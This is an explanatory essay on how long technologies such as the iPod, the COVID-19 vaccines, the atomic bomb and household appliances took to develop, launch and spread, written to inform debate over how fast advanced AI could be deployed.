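# How long new technologies take to reach the market, and what that implies for how fast AI could spread

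## What does it mean to say that the iPod took ten months?

A new technology reaches the public in stages. An inventor builds a first working version, a company turns it into a product and puts it on sale, and buyers gradually take it up. Historians, economists and marketing researchers have measured how long these stages took for technologies such as music players, television sets and power plants, and their figures range from less than a year to several decades.

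The measurements bear on a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people fear that a company could build an AI system much more capable than today's and put it into wide use before legislators, regulators and the public could understand it, let alone make rules for it. Others reply that new technologies have usually spread slowly and that AI will leave societies time to adapt. The fear looks reasonable if a product can go from nothing to the shops within a year, but much less so if that normally takes decades.

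The iPod, the pocket music player that Apple put on sale in November 2001, is a well-known example of a product that reached the market quickly. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, includes it at around 290 days on *Fast*, his web page of ambitious projects that people finished quickly. News reports such as AppleInsider's *First iPod went from conception to shipping product in ten months* round the figure up. Ten months is a fair figure for the time Apple spent on the iPod, but measuring with the dates of its parts, its predecessors and its eventual popularity gives durations from about six months to more than twenty years.

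### From the first phone call to the shops

Collison took his dates from Tony Fadell, the engineer who led the project. According to AppleInsider's timeline, Apple first called Fadell in the first week of January 2001 and met him in the third. In the fourth week he started work as a consultant, to find out what kind of music player Apple could build. 9to5Mac quotes him as saying that when he arrived there was "No team, prototype, designs, nothing".

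Fadell told the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2020) that Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, approved the project in the third or fourth week of March. Apple was barely breaking even, and staff who wanted every resource for the Macintosh computer resisted lending people to a side project. Jobs told Fadell to report anyone who got in the way. Fadell recalls that the resistance stopped after four or five such calls.

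Fadell became an employee in mid-April, and on his second day he flew to Taiwan to look for a contract manufacturer to build the device. He describes the trip, and the team of 30 to 35 people he built from scratch, in Next Big Idea Club's *Lessons on Innovation from iPod and Nest Creator Tony Fadell*. His first hire joined in May. Apple presented the iPod on October 23 at a price of $399 (Apple, 2001). On November 9 the company announced that the device was shipping and would be in shops the next day (Apple, 2001).

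A product's *development time* runs from its *project start*, the date a team begins work on that particular product, to its *market launch*, the date customers can first buy or use it. The iPod project started in late January 2001, and the product launched on November 10. Counting back 290 days from the launch gives January 24, which fits the week Fadell began as a consultant, so the iPod's development time was about nine and a half months.

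The iPod's launch date is public, but the project's start date is much less certain, and Fadell has given more than one. He told Ferriss it was late January, but said early February in the Next Big Idea Club interview. In that interview, he counted only the seven months from Jobs's approval to the October announcement as development time. A New York Times article, summarized in MacTech's *History behind development of the iPod* (2004), gave a figure of six months.

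These accounts may all be right, since a feasibility study, a formal approval and a first hire are all reasonable starting points. An earlier start is also defensible. In 2000 Apple bought the music program that became iTunes, and Fadell told Ferriss that this purchase led the company to want its own device. The engineer's essay *Moving fast in hardware* also says that Apple looked into making a music player as early as 2000 but couldn't find good enough parts. If that search counts as part of the project, the iPod took a year or more.

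### What already existed in January 2001

Fadell had no designs at Apple, but he was already working on a mainstream digital music player when the company called. He was running Fuse Systems, a startup that hoped to sell one but could not raise the money. Former Fuse colleagues joined him on the iPod, as did people from General Magic, where he had worked earlier, according to a CNET article excerpted by the blogger Michael Tsai in *iPod at 20* (2021).

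The iPod played MP3 files, which shrink recorded music to less than an eighth of its size on a compact disc with little audible loss. *The mp3 History*, a timeline from Fraunhofer IIS, the German research institute that developed much of the format, begins in the early 1970s, when Dieter Seitzer of Erlangen-Nuremberg University began working on how to send high-quality speech over telephone lines. An international working group finished the technical development in December 1991, and the standard's first edition came out in August 1993.

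In 1994 Fraunhofer IIS built a prototype portable MP3 player with no moving parts, which held about a minute of music. Harald Popp, one of the developers, recalls in TechRadar's *Foxy music* that it had a one-megabyte memory chip. He says he and his colleagues thought it was only a matter of years before flash memory (chips that keep their contents without power) became cheap enough for affordable players. The first two portable MP3 players on the market, Saehan's MPMan in Korea and Diamond Multimedia's Rio in the United States, appeared in 1998. Players with hard drives came out in 2000, including one from HanGo that stored up to 80 hours of music on a five-gigabyte laptop drive.

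Apple entered a small market, where more than a dozen players already existed and sales in 2000 were only 500,000 units. When Apple announced the iPod, it said the device took up 20 percent as much space as existing hard-drive players.

That reduction in size depended on a new 1.8-inch hard drive from Toshiba. If 9to5Mac's reconstruction is right, Jon Rubinstein, Apple's head of hardware engineering, had come across the drive by early January 2001, before Fadell began work. Apple also secured an exclusive supply agreement. In posts collected in *iPod and Other History via Tony Fadell* (Tsai, 2020), Fadell calls this agreement even more important than the drive itself, because it gave Apple the part more than three years before any competitor.

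Most of the remaining parts also came from outside the team:

- PortalPlayer, a startup that made processors for MP3 players, supplied the main chip and a reference design, meaning a ready-made circuit plan that customers can copy. *Moving fast in hardware* estimates that the plan got Apple about 80 percent of the way to the final electronics.
- Pixo, another startup, supplied the software behind the on-screen menus.
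- The power supply and the display driver followed circuits from earlier Apple products.
- iTunes, which Apple had released on January 9, 2001, handled the music on the owner's computer. Apple had distributed it to over six million users by the day of the iPod's announcement, according to Apple (2001).

*Moving fast in hardware* also reports that about 280 PortalPlayer employees dropped their other customers to work for Apple. That is eight times the size of Fadell's own team, and would mean that far more than a few dozen people built the iPod. The number may be unreliable, because the essay also puts Jobs's approval in May instead of March, and Fadell remembers PortalPlayer as a "tiny unknown startup", which fits poorly with a staff of 280. Whatever the exact count, Apple bought in work that other firms had begun years earlier, and the 290 days don't include those years.

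The project was still hard. Fadell relied on a chip supplier that had already failed to deliver once, and poor battery life almost stopped the launch. But his team's task was to choose, combine and improve parts that mostly already worked.

### Dating the invention

The *invention* of a technology is its first working version, whoever built it. Researchers usually date it by a laboratory prototype or a patent. *Invention-to-launch time* is the time from invention to market launch. If Fraunhofer's 1994 prototype counts as the invention of the portable MP3 player, the iPod's invention-to-launch time is about seven years. For portable MP3 players in general, it is about four years, because Saehan and Diamond launched theirs before Apple did.

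An older candidate is the patent application that two British inventors, Kane Kramer and James Campbell, filed on November 2, 1981, for a portable system that stored music digitally. *Portable data processing and storage system* (Kramer and Campbell, 1985) describes a card the size of a credit card, with eight megabytes of memory, enough for about three and a half minutes of music. The listener plugs the card into a small replay unit, which supplies the power and the controls. In the American version of the patent, which has the same title, the inventors foresaw record shops that would load blank cards with whatever song the customer asked for.

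The iPod went on sale twenty years and eight days after that application. But 1981 may not be the right date for the invention, since a patent application shows that someone had a design, which may be some way from a working device. Kramer and Campbell also preferred magnetic bubble memory, a type of storage that neither the flash players of 1998 nor the hard-drive players of 2000 used. A researcher who dates inventions by patents would still use 1981, while one who requires a working prototype would use 1994, so their published durations would differ by thirteen years.

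Storage accounts for much of the delay. The iPod's five-gigabyte drive held about 600 times as much data as the card of 1981 and about 5,000 times as much as the prototype of 1994. Kramer and Campbell could describe a digital music player, but nobody could yet buy enough memory to make one worth owning. By 2001 the drive, the chips and the compression format were all on sale. These technologies took most of the twenty years to mature, and a well-led team then needed nine and a half months to turn them into the iPod.

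### From launch to popularity

The first iPod worked only with Apple's Macintosh computers, which few people owned. Apple had sold roughly 125,000 iPods by the end of December 2001, according to *Moving fast in hardware*. Interest then faded. Fadell told Ferriss that the first model was "cool, and then nobody bought it", the second did slightly better, and the iPod became a success only with its third generation.

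Apple's financial results support his account. Apple (2004) reported in January that it had shipped 733,000 iPods in the quarter that ended in December 2003, 235 percent more than a year earlier. That implies it shipped only about 219,000 in the Christmas quarter of 2002. For the quarter that ended in September 2004, Apple (2004) reported 2,016,000. In fiscal 2004, which ended with that quarter, sales rose by 370 percent to 4.4 million, according to a summary of Apple's annual report by the newsletter Focus on Risk - Silicon Valley. In fiscal 2005 they reached 22.5 million, as Tech Monitor reported from the next year's filing.

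A *sales takeoff* is the point after launch when sales, until then very low, start growing fast. The iPod's came in fiscal 2004, between two and three years after launch. Several changes helped. Apple made the iPod work with Windows computers, which Jobs resisted and agreed to only after consulting the technology columnist Walt Mossberg. Fadell also credits a steady supply of cheaper models. Neither change was related to how quickly his team built the first iPod.

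*Diffusion* is the spread of a launched technology among its possible users, and it continues long after takeoff. Studies of diffusion often ask when a technology came into *widespread use*, which they define as a stated share of its eventual use, such as 20 percent of the peak number in use. Without a count of working iPods, we can use sales as a rough guide. Apple had sold fewer than 30 million iPods by September 2005, nearly four years after launch. That was less than a tenth of its sales in the first ten years, which came to over 300 million according to MacDailyNews' *Happy 10th Birthday, Apple iPod!* (2011). Since many buyers were replacing an old iPod, the share of eventual users who had one by 2005 was probably higher than a tenth.

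### One product, many durations

The table pairs each possible starting point with two end points: the market launch on November 10, 2001, and the takeoff, dated here to early 2004, the middle of Apple's 2004 fiscal year.

| The clock starts when ... | Date | Time to market launch | Time to sales takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fadell makes his first hire | May 2001 | 6 months | nearly 3 years |
| Jobs approves the project | late March 2001 | 7½ months | 3 years |
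| Fadell begins as a consultant (project start) | late January 2001 | 9½ months | just over 3 years |
| portable players with hard drives go on sale | 2000 | 1 to 2 years | about 4 years |
| portable MP3 players go on sale | 1998 | about 3½ years | about 6 years |
| Fraunhofer IIS builds a prototype player | 1994 | about 7 years | about 10 years |
| Kramer and Campbell apply for their patent | November 1981 | 20 years | over 22 years |

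The longest duration is about 45 times the shortest. The difference comes from the choice of dates, and hardly any of it from disputed facts.

The relevant row of the table depends on who had to respond, and to what. Record companies that worried about copying could see the threat in the MP3 format itself, and by 1999, two years before the iPod, the music industry had set up the Secure Digital Music Initiative to promote copy protection. Anyone who had to respond to the iPod itself had far less time than the table suggests, because Apple kept the project secret. It even put an early prototype in an oversized, mostly empty case so that it would not look like the real product. The public learned of the iPod on October 23 and could buy it 18 days later.

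But hardly anyone owned one at first. Effects that depended on millions of people carrying an iPod were still more than two years away at launch, while an effect that needed only one working device would have been possible before Apple announced anything. Whether AI could arrive too fast for governments likewise depends on what counts as arrival. A government might have to act before a company finishes a system, before customers can use it, or before most of the economy depends on it, and these can be years apart.

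### What one case can say about the next

The iPod shows that a development time under ten months is possible, but one case can't show how common that is. That requires a *base rate*, which is how often, or how fast, something has happened in a set of past cases, called the *reference class*. To estimate the chance that a company will launch a new device within a year of starting the project, a forecaster picks a class of comparable devices and counts how many launched that quickly.

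The count depends heavily on which products are in the class. Among four new Apple devices, for example, only the iPod reached customers within a year. 9to5Mac estimates that the iPhone took about two and a half years from the serious start of the project, after a couple of years of exploration. The iPad mini took somewhat under two years and the Apple Watch nearly three. Four cases are very few, though, and the later products had to meet demand for millions of units a month, which Apple did not face in 2001.

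Suppose instead that the class is portable devices that Fadell worked on. General Magic needed more than four years to ship the first version of its software for a pocket computer, and the company failed. Fuse ran out of options before it had a player to sell. The iPod took nine and a half months. An average over finished products would leave out Fuse and make the record look better than it was. We can't get base rates from Collison's page either, because he picked its entries for their speed.

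The iPod's history suggests that one way to choose a class is to ask how many of the necessary parts already work. A company adding a feature to an AI model it already runs is roughly where Apple was in January 2001, so a development time of months is a sensible first guess. A company whose plan still depends on an unsolved research problem is closer to where Kramer and Campbell were in 1981. The nine and a half months would begin only after that problem was solved, and how long that would take is unknown.

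## How long does a company need to develop a product, and how fast can it go?

Most published figures on development time come from surveys in which managers report how long their company's projects take. The Product Development and Management Association (PDMA), a professional body, has run the longest series, with five surveys since 1990. Managers at 651 companies in 37 countries replied to the 2021 survey. *Best practices in new product development and innovation* (Knudsen, von Zedtwitz and colleagues, 2023) reports that a "radical" innovation typically took these companies 52 weeks and a "significant" one 43 weeks.

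The PDMA Handbook of New Product Development's *Introduction to the Survey* defines similar categories. Radical innovations are products new to the world. The middle category covers product lines new to the company, additions to existing lines and major revisions. Incremental innovations are small improvements, cost reductions and repositionings (presenting the same product to customers in a new way).

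Abbie Griffin, a marketing professor at the University of Utah who co-wrote the 2021 study, also analyzed earlier rounds of the survey. Radical projects took roughly three and a half years in the 1995 round (383 respondents) and about two years in the 2004 round (416 respondents). Incremental projects took little more than half a year in 2004, and that has barely changed since. Going by these surveys, a company needs six or seven months for a minor change and a year or more for something entirely new.

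### How far to trust the survey figures

The 52 weeks probably understate how long a truly new product takes. Managers decide for themselves which projects count as radical, and two in five companies in the 2021 survey classed more than a fifth of their projects that way. Few companies can be launching new-to-the-world products at that rate. In *Best practices in new product development* (2023), a university's account of the study, von Zedtwitz gives the move from old cell phones to smartphones and a therapy for a previously incurable disease as examples of radical innovation, and both take more than a year. But the respondents also included banks, consultancies and travel agencies, whose new services need no factory or clinical trial.

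The apparent speed-up is uncertain too. Radical projects took 85 weeks in the 2012 survey, so they seem to have become 38 percent faster in nine years. But the sample also changed almost completely. North American companies gave 198 of the 453 answers in 2012 and only 39 of the 651 in 2021, and Knudsen and colleagues advise caution in comparing the rounds.

Development time also depends on when a project is considered to start. The 2021 article gives times in weeks without defining the starting point. Markham and Lee (2013), in *The Best vs. the Rest*, divided the 2012 figures into the "front end", when a company looks for ideas and chooses among them, and development itself. Nearly all the time saved since 2004 came from development. IRI's *TVP*, a guide to innovation metrics, lets a company count either from the day it approves a project and assigns people to it or from the day it identifies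 the customer's need.

The benchmarking organization APQC measures development time from the assignment of resources to the end of test marketing, when a company tries prototypes on potential buyers. For improvements to existing products, APQC's *Cycle time in days from the start of design and development* gives a median of 80 days across 1,579 companies. That is much less than the half year in the PDMA surveys, partly because it leaves out the search for ideas and the launch.

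IndustryWeek's *The Manufacturing Value Chain Report* measured the time from the start of design until a product was ready for sale. That time averaged 100 days or less at 38 percent of manufacturing operations, and 300 days or more at only 19 percent. The iPod's 290 days would be towards the slow end. Apple was quick for a company making its first music player, but most product development changes something the company already makes.

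### Cars, airliners and medicines

Averages across all industries hide very large differences, and most individual industries have no reliable average. *R&D Life Cycles* (Rappa, 2015), a briefing for Connecticut's legislature, found a reliable average only for medicines.

Car development is better documented than that of most products. Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto of Harvard Business School compared car projects of the 1980s and found that Japanese makers took just under four years from concept to sale, while American makers took about five. Some Chinese electric-car makers now take around two.

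Airliners take longer, and their makers often misjudge how long. Boeing launched the 787 program in April 2004 and promised the first aircraft for 2008. The first customer received its plane in September 2011, more than seven years after the launch and over three years late.

Rappa cites a US Government Accountability Office figure of 15 years, on average, to discover, develop and review a new drug. That includes the laboratory search for a promising substance, so it covers more than development time in the sense used here. The average also counts only drugs that succeeded, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved.

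### Where the time goes

In many companies, projects spend much of their time waiting for staff. Cooper (2021), in *Accelerating innovation*, describes a maker of baby-care products near Vienna that had 16 projects under way. They needed the equivalent of 61 full-time technical staff, but the company had 26. Two projects with executive sponsors took two-thirds of those people, while the project that came top in a later ranking had the equivalent of half a full-time person and needed three. Managers then put ten projects on hold and moved their staff to the other six, which let the important projects progress without the engineers working any faster.

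Other delays come from testing. In another of Cooper's examples, a supplier to the paper industry had to try each new component in a customer's factory. Each trial took 8 to 14 months, partly because the customer had to stop production for it. Trials often failed and had to start again, so this stage could last three years. A task force traced the delays to more than a dozen causes, including too little technical testing beforehand, and worked out remedies for each. The trials then became considerably shorter.

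*Product Development Cycle Time & Commercial Success* (Gonzalez, 1997) summarizes a study by Marc Meyer and James Utterback of 24 products from one large firm. Development took longer when a product combined more technologies, when those technologies were new to the firm, and when the firm had to find new customers or sales channels. Projects with larger budgets also took longer, presumably because the firm gave more money to the harder ones.

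Meyer and Utterback found no link between development speed and success as the firm's managers judged it, and they warned that rushing when the technology is very uncertain could cause failure. Christopher Ittner and David Larcker found little evidence that speed alone improved profits or sales growth in their study of 184 car and computer organizations, which Gonzalez also summarizes. So companies often have good reasons not to develop products as fast as they can.

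Companies often launch products later than planned. At the median company, only 75 percent of new-product projects launch on time, according to APQC's *Measure and improve product development performance*. SolidWorks' *Why 52% of Manufacturers Miss Launch Dates and How PLM Fixes It* (2026) reports that more than half of 298 manufacturers miss their launch dates, though SolidWorks sells the software it recommends as a solution.

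Good management makes product development somewhat faster. The companies that Knudsen and colleagues rank as the best performers develop products 20 to 25 percent faster than the rest. The fastest projects on record took a fifth of the usual time for their field or less, so their speed must have other causes.

### The COVID-19 vaccines, step by step

Before 2020, the fastest vaccine development on record was that of the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. The first two COVID-19 vaccines authorized in the United States each took less than a year. Both deliver messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the virus's "spike" protein. The body's cells make the spike, and the immune system learns to recognize it.

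Chinese scientists and an Australian colleague published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. The American company Moderna, working with the US National Institutes of Health, then went through these steps:

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the published sequence to a finished vaccine design | January 11 to January 13 | 2 |
| Making the first batch for human trials | January 13 to February 7 | 25 |
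| Checking the batch, getting permission and recruiting the first volunteer | February 7 to March 16 | 38 |
| Small trials of safety, dose and immune response | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Large trial of whether the vaccine prevents disease | July 27 to November 30 | 126 |
| Review by the US regulator | November 30 to December 18 | 18 |
| **Total** | | **342** |

Design took less than one percent of the time, and human trials took three-quarters of it.

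The German company BioNTech started later than Moderna but finished sooner. Cooper says its chief executive, Ugur Sahin, read about the virus on a Friday in late January and told his board the following Monday that the company would make a vaccine. Staff worked seven days a week in two separate teams, so that an infection in one would not stop the other. BioNTech partnered with the American drug company Pfizer in March, gave the vaccine to its first volunteers on April 23, and began its large trial on July 27, the same day Moderna did.

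Britain authorized the vaccine on December 2, 326 days after the sequence was published. Cooper, who puts the project at 10.5 months, mistakenly names Canada as the first developed country to approve it, on December 9. The first patient outside a trial received a dose on December 8, 316 days after Sahin's Monday meeting. By that count, development took about four weeks longer than the iPod's.

#### What was ready beforehand

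Moderna could design a vaccine in two days because others had spent decades developing the parts. Researchers first got mRNA to produce proteins in living mice in 1990. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter the molecule so that it no longer set off a harmful immune reaction. The tiny fat particles that carry mRNA into cells had been used in an approved medicine since 2018.

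Scientists already knew the spike from two related viruses, which caused the SARS outbreak of 2002 and the MERS outbreak of 2012. While working on MERS, government and university scientists had found that two small changes hold the spike in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health were already collaborating on a MERS vaccine, so in January 2020 they could apply the same two changes to the new sequence. mRNA vaccines took about thirty years to go from invention to launch, counting from the mouse experiment of 1990, though a stricter definition of a working version would give a later start.

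#### How the trials and the factories overlapped

Vaccine makers normally finish one stage, study the results and then decide whether to pay for the next. In 2020 they overlapped the stages. Moderna began its second trial in May while the first was still running, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file.

Manufacturing overlapped with testing. Moderna hired the Swiss manufacturer Lonza on May 1, nearly three months before the large trial began, and a Lonza plant in the United States made its first batches in July. A failed trial would have made those doses worthless. Cooper notes that ordering production equipment before trials end is risky for any company, but often worth it for the earlier launch. Moderna carried little of that risk because the US government gave it about $2.5 billion. Pfizer took no federal money for development and risked about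 $2 billion of its own. The US government had ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer, but the order depended on the vaccine being authorized.

The epidemic also sped up the trials. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill to show a difference between the vaccine and a placebo. Moderna's final analysis included 196 cases among about 30,000 people, and Pfizer's included 170 among about 44,000. These cases accumulated quickly because infections surged in the autumn of 2020. With a rarer disease, the same trial could have taken years, regardless of its budget.

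The American regulator still required the large trial and asked for two months of safety data after the last dose for at least half the participants. At first, it accepted less evidence than it would for an ordinary license, and Pfizer's vaccine received full approval only on August 23, 2021, 590 days after the sequence was published. Russia relaxed its requirements much further, registering its Sputnik V vaccine on August 11, 2020, after trials in 76 people and before the large trial had begun.

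### A bomb, a fighter and a piece of software

The Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, is the usual example of how fast a government can develop a new technology. The US Army set up the project in August 1942, and the first bomb exploded in a test on July 16, 1945, just under three years later. The physics was new, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938. When the Army took over, nobody had achieved a controlled chain reaction.

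General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, dealt with the uncertainty by paying for several solutions at once. His contractors built three kinds of plant to separate the right form of uranium, and reactors to produce plutonium as an alternative. Construction of one plant was well advanced before engineers had a usable material for the filters its process depended on. In July 1944 the scientists switched from their first design for a plutonium bomb to another that was already under study. The project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed more than 100,000 people.

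The P-80, an early American jet fighter, took much less time. In June 1943 the aircraft maker Lockheed gave the engineer Kelly Johnson a small team, a makeshift workshop and 180 days to build a prototype. He delivered it in 143. The engine, the hardest part of a jet, came ready-made from Britain. But the prototype did not fly until January 1944, after a damaged engine was replaced, and the production version needed a larger American engine and a substantial redesign. A handful reached Europe before the war ended, but none were used in combat during it.

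Git is a program that keeps track of changes to software, and most programmers now use it. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, began writing it on April 3, 2005, after the owner of the tool that Linux developers relied on withdrew the free version. Four days later he was using Git to manage its own code, and by mid-June it managed a full Linux release. It helped that Torvalds had used the earlier tool for about three years and knew what he wanted. The first version was only about a thousand lines of code, and nobody had to approve or manufacture it. Its users were programmers who could tolerate faults and fix them themselves.

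### What the fast projects had in common

Nearly all of these projects began with parts that already worked. Johnson had an engine, Moderna had a delivery system and a stabilized spike protein, and Apple had a hard drive and a chip. This is consistent with Meyer and Utterback's finding that new technologies lengthen a project. The exception, the Manhattan Project, took three years and a vast budget, while the others took days or months.

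Running steps in parallel was almost as common, and it usually meant spending money before anyone knew whether the product would work. Waiting for each result before paying for the next step saves money when a project fails, but Groves and the vaccine makers gave up that saving to gain time. Few companies would do so for an ordinary product, so their normal development times are weak evidence of how fast they could go if a government covered the losses.

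Groves, Johnson and Torvalds could each settle most questions on their own, as Steve Jobs could at Apple. The vaccines fit this pattern less well. Sahin could commit BioNTech within a weekend, but the whole effort also needed Pfizer, outside manufacturers, hospitals and regulators in many countries. It seems an organization can do without a single chief if everyone involved prioritizes the same project.

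Approval mattered only where a law required it, and no law required it for Git or the iPod. The Army was both the customer for the atomic bomb and the judge of whether it was ready, and it dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design. Vaccine regulators, under pressure to hurry, cut their review to weeks, but they could not shorten the time it takes to see whether vaccinated people fall ill. A product that needs neither approval nor a long real-world trial can go from working prototype to users much faster than a medicine can.

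All these features come from projects that succeeded, though. Many failed projects may have had them too, so the successes alone don't show which features mattered.

### Patrick Collison's list as evidence

The P-80, Git, Moderna's vaccine and the iPod all appear on Collison's *Fast* page. Its entries were picked for their speed, so we can't use them to estimate the base rate of fast projects. Suppose people start 10,000 ambitious projects. If one percent finish remarkably quickly, a collector has 100 to choose from, and if 20 percent do, he has 2,000. Either number is enough to fill a page with a few dozen good stories, so we can't work out from the page which percentage is closer to the truth. The error of counting only the successes is called *survivorship bias*.

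The list also uses different endpoints. Moderna's figure of about 45 days ends when the company shipped its first batch for a trial, almost ten months before authorization. The P-80's 143 days end with an aircraft that had not yet flown. The Boeing 747's 930 days end with the completion of the first aircraft, 16 months before the 747 carried passengers. Only some entries, such as the iPod, run to market launch. Others, such as the Empire State Building, are construction projects that used known methods.

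The list is still useful, because a single true case refutes the claim that nobody can develop a vaccine in under four years. It also gives a rough idea of the shortest possible times, while the surveys describe the usual ones. Neither source gives the chance that an urgent, well-funded project will succeed quickly. To estimate that, we need a set of projects chosen before anyone knew the results.

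### Urgent programs that failed or ran late

Operation Warp Speed, the American government's 2020 vaccine program, provides a small set of this kind. It made large financial commitments to six vaccines against the same disease. Two of the six, Moderna's and Pfizer's, met the timetable, with the US regulator authorizing them by the end of the year. Johnson & Johnson's followed in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. AstraZeneca's was used in Britain and many other countries but never won authorization in the United States. Neither did the one from Sanofi and GSK, whose first version produced too weak an immune response in older people. The program had aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021, and by the end of that month it had about a fifth of them.

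Companies outside those six also failed. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine producers, abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021. CureVac, a German company that had worked on mRNA since 2000, found that its vaccine was only 48 percent effective and withdrew it. CureVac had money, urgency and the same basic technology as Moderna, but it used mRNA without Karikó and Weissman's alteration. Many researchers suspect that this forced it to use too low a dose.

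The search for an HIV vaccine has gone far worse. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years and more than ten billion dollars later, no regulator had licensed one. HIV mutates so fast that an immune response to one version often fails against the next, and almost nobody clears the infection naturally. Most COVID-19 patients recovered, so researchers knew from the start that the immune system could defeat the virus and roughly what a vaccine had to imitate. HIV researchers had no such model, and more money or urgency could not give them one.

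## How long have inventions taken to reach shops and then wide use?

Development times leave out any years an invention waited for a company to take it up, and the years a launched product took to find buyers. Marketing scholars and energy researchers have tried to measure these longer periods by collecting dates from patents, reference books and sales records. Their averages range from eight years to at least fifty. As with the iPod, much of the difference comes from which events the researchers choose as the start and end.

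### From the last patent to the first real sales

Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, studied 32 household products sold in the United States (ten large appliances, eleven smaller household goods and eleven electronic devices) to measure what they call incubation, the period when a product basically works but hardly anyone buys it. The zipper had a long incubation. Companies tried to sell the modern version, patented in 1913, but sales took off only in the 1930s.

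Each product's time to market is measured from the year of the last patent filing before launch to the year substantial sales began. Earlier patents often existed, so starting from the last one makes the times shorter. Researchers in this field usually say substantial sales begin in the year sales reach 1 to 3 percent of their peak or of their eventual total.

Incubation lasted 8.3 years on average, with a median of 7. Fourteen of the 32 products needed five years or less, and three needed more than fifteen. Annual sales took another 19.6 years on average to peak, excluding four products whose sales had not yet peaked. The table shows nine of the 32 products.

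| Product | Last patent | Launch | Years between | Years from launch to peak sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 1889 | 1912 | 23 | 49 |
| Room air conditioner | 1911 | 1933 | 22 | 26 |
| Video recorder | 1958 | 1975 | 17 | no peak yet |
| Black-and-white television | 1927 | 1939 | 12 | 26 |
| Microwave oven | 1945 | 1955 | 10 | 32 |
| Refrigerator | 1905 | 1913 | 8 | 24 |
| Color television | 1949 | 1954 | 5 | 14 |
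| Trash compactor | 1970 | 1971 | 1 | 3 |
| Electric knife | 1963 | 1963 | 0 | 2 |

Products with a long incubation usually took a long time to reach peak sales as well. The correlation was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. To study the link, Kohli and colleagues used a standard model of how products spread, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Bass assumed that some people buy a new product on their own initiative and others because earlier buyers have influenced them. Let *F* be the share of all eventual buyers who already own the product. The rate at which the remaining people buy it is then

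*p* + *qF*

where *p* stands for independent buying and *q* for imitation. At the start *F* is zero, so only *p* matters. As more people own the product, imitation takes over, and sales rise until the supply of new buyers runs low. The peak comes after ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*) years.

Across the 32 products, *p* averaged 0.0076 and *q* averaged 0.276. With those values, fewer than one in a hundred eventual buyers would buy on their own initiative in the first year, and sales would peak after about 13 years. Halving *p* would delay the peak to about 15 years. Products with a long incubation tended to have a low *p*, so whatever put off the first buyers seems to have slowed later sales too.

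Kohli and colleagues also tested whether incubation time helps forecast sales in the first years after launch. Forecasts that combined early sales with the type of product and its launch year were wrong by 33 percent on average. Adding incubation time cut the error to 26 percent. But forecasters can use this method only once substantial sales have begun, because the length of the incubation isn't known until then.

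The 8.3-year period probably ends too early. For 26 of the 32 products, the sales figures start after the stated launch year, and the average gap across the whole sample is six years. The microwave oven, for example, has a launch date of 1955 but sales figures only from 1970. Some early records may be lost, but Kohli and colleagues point out that trade associations often don't count very small sales. Many of their launch dates therefore seem to mark the first sales, however small, which would make the 8.3 years closer to the time from invention to launch.

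The invention dates are rough too. Most come from popular reference books and histories of technology, and only three of the 32 come from the patent office's gazette.

### From launch to takeoff

Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, studied 30 consumer and industrial products that companies introduced in the United States over 150 years. On average, 30 years passed between invention and commercialization, and sales stayed low for another 14 years before taking off, according to a summary by Bento and Wilson (2016) in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*.

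Researchers need a rule for recognizing a takeoff, because a product that sells 100 units one year and 300 the next has tripled its sales without becoming popular. *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) uses a threshold that falls as sales rise, so a product with tiny sales needs a much larger percentage jump to count as taking off than one with substantial sales. The rule identified the takeoff correctly in over 90 percent of the product categories studied.

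An average of 14 years gives a poor idea of the typical product, because the times vary so much. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, list the years of low sales for 30 American markets. Counting from launch to the first year after the low-sales period, the average is again about 14 years, but the median is only 10. A few very slow products pull the average up:

- The compact disc player took off after two years, the turbojet engine and the mobile phone after three, and the radio and the home freezer after four.
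- The dishwasher needed 30 years, piezoelectric crystals (which turn pressure into electricity and back) 32, and the electric blanket 37.

Five of the 30 products took off in under five years, and eight took more than twenty, so an estimate of 14 years would be far off for most of them.

The personal computer was somewhat quicker than the median. Engineers had the idea in the 1950s, the technology made it possible in the 1960s, and the first commercial models appeared in 1974. Sales took off eight years later, in 1982, when companies sold over three million computers, 291 percent more than in 1981. That implies sales of nearly 800,000 in 1981, the last year of the "low" period. So a product can have many users before its takeoff, and a government that waited for the takeoff before paying attention would start late.

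### From the laboratory to a fifth of peak use

Energy researchers measure how long technologies take to go from invention to wide use because, if that takes several decades, those still in the laboratory will do little to reduce emissions by 2050. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) traced 13 technologies, including power plants, light bulbs, batteries and consumer products.

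The researchers generally date an invention to the first laboratory test of a prototype, anywhere in the world. Launch is the year when customers could first buy the product or, for power plants, when the first commercial unit supplied the grid. Widespread use begins when the number in use or, for power plants, the installed capacity reaches 20 percent of its peak. For most of the technologies, they took the dates of launch and widespread use from a single country that adopted the technology early. They accept that the 20 percent threshold is a matter of judgment, and that 15 or even 50 percent could also work.

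| Technology | Market | Invention | Launch | 20% of peak use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television | world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machine | UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| Video recorder | UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery | world | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Mobile phone | US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
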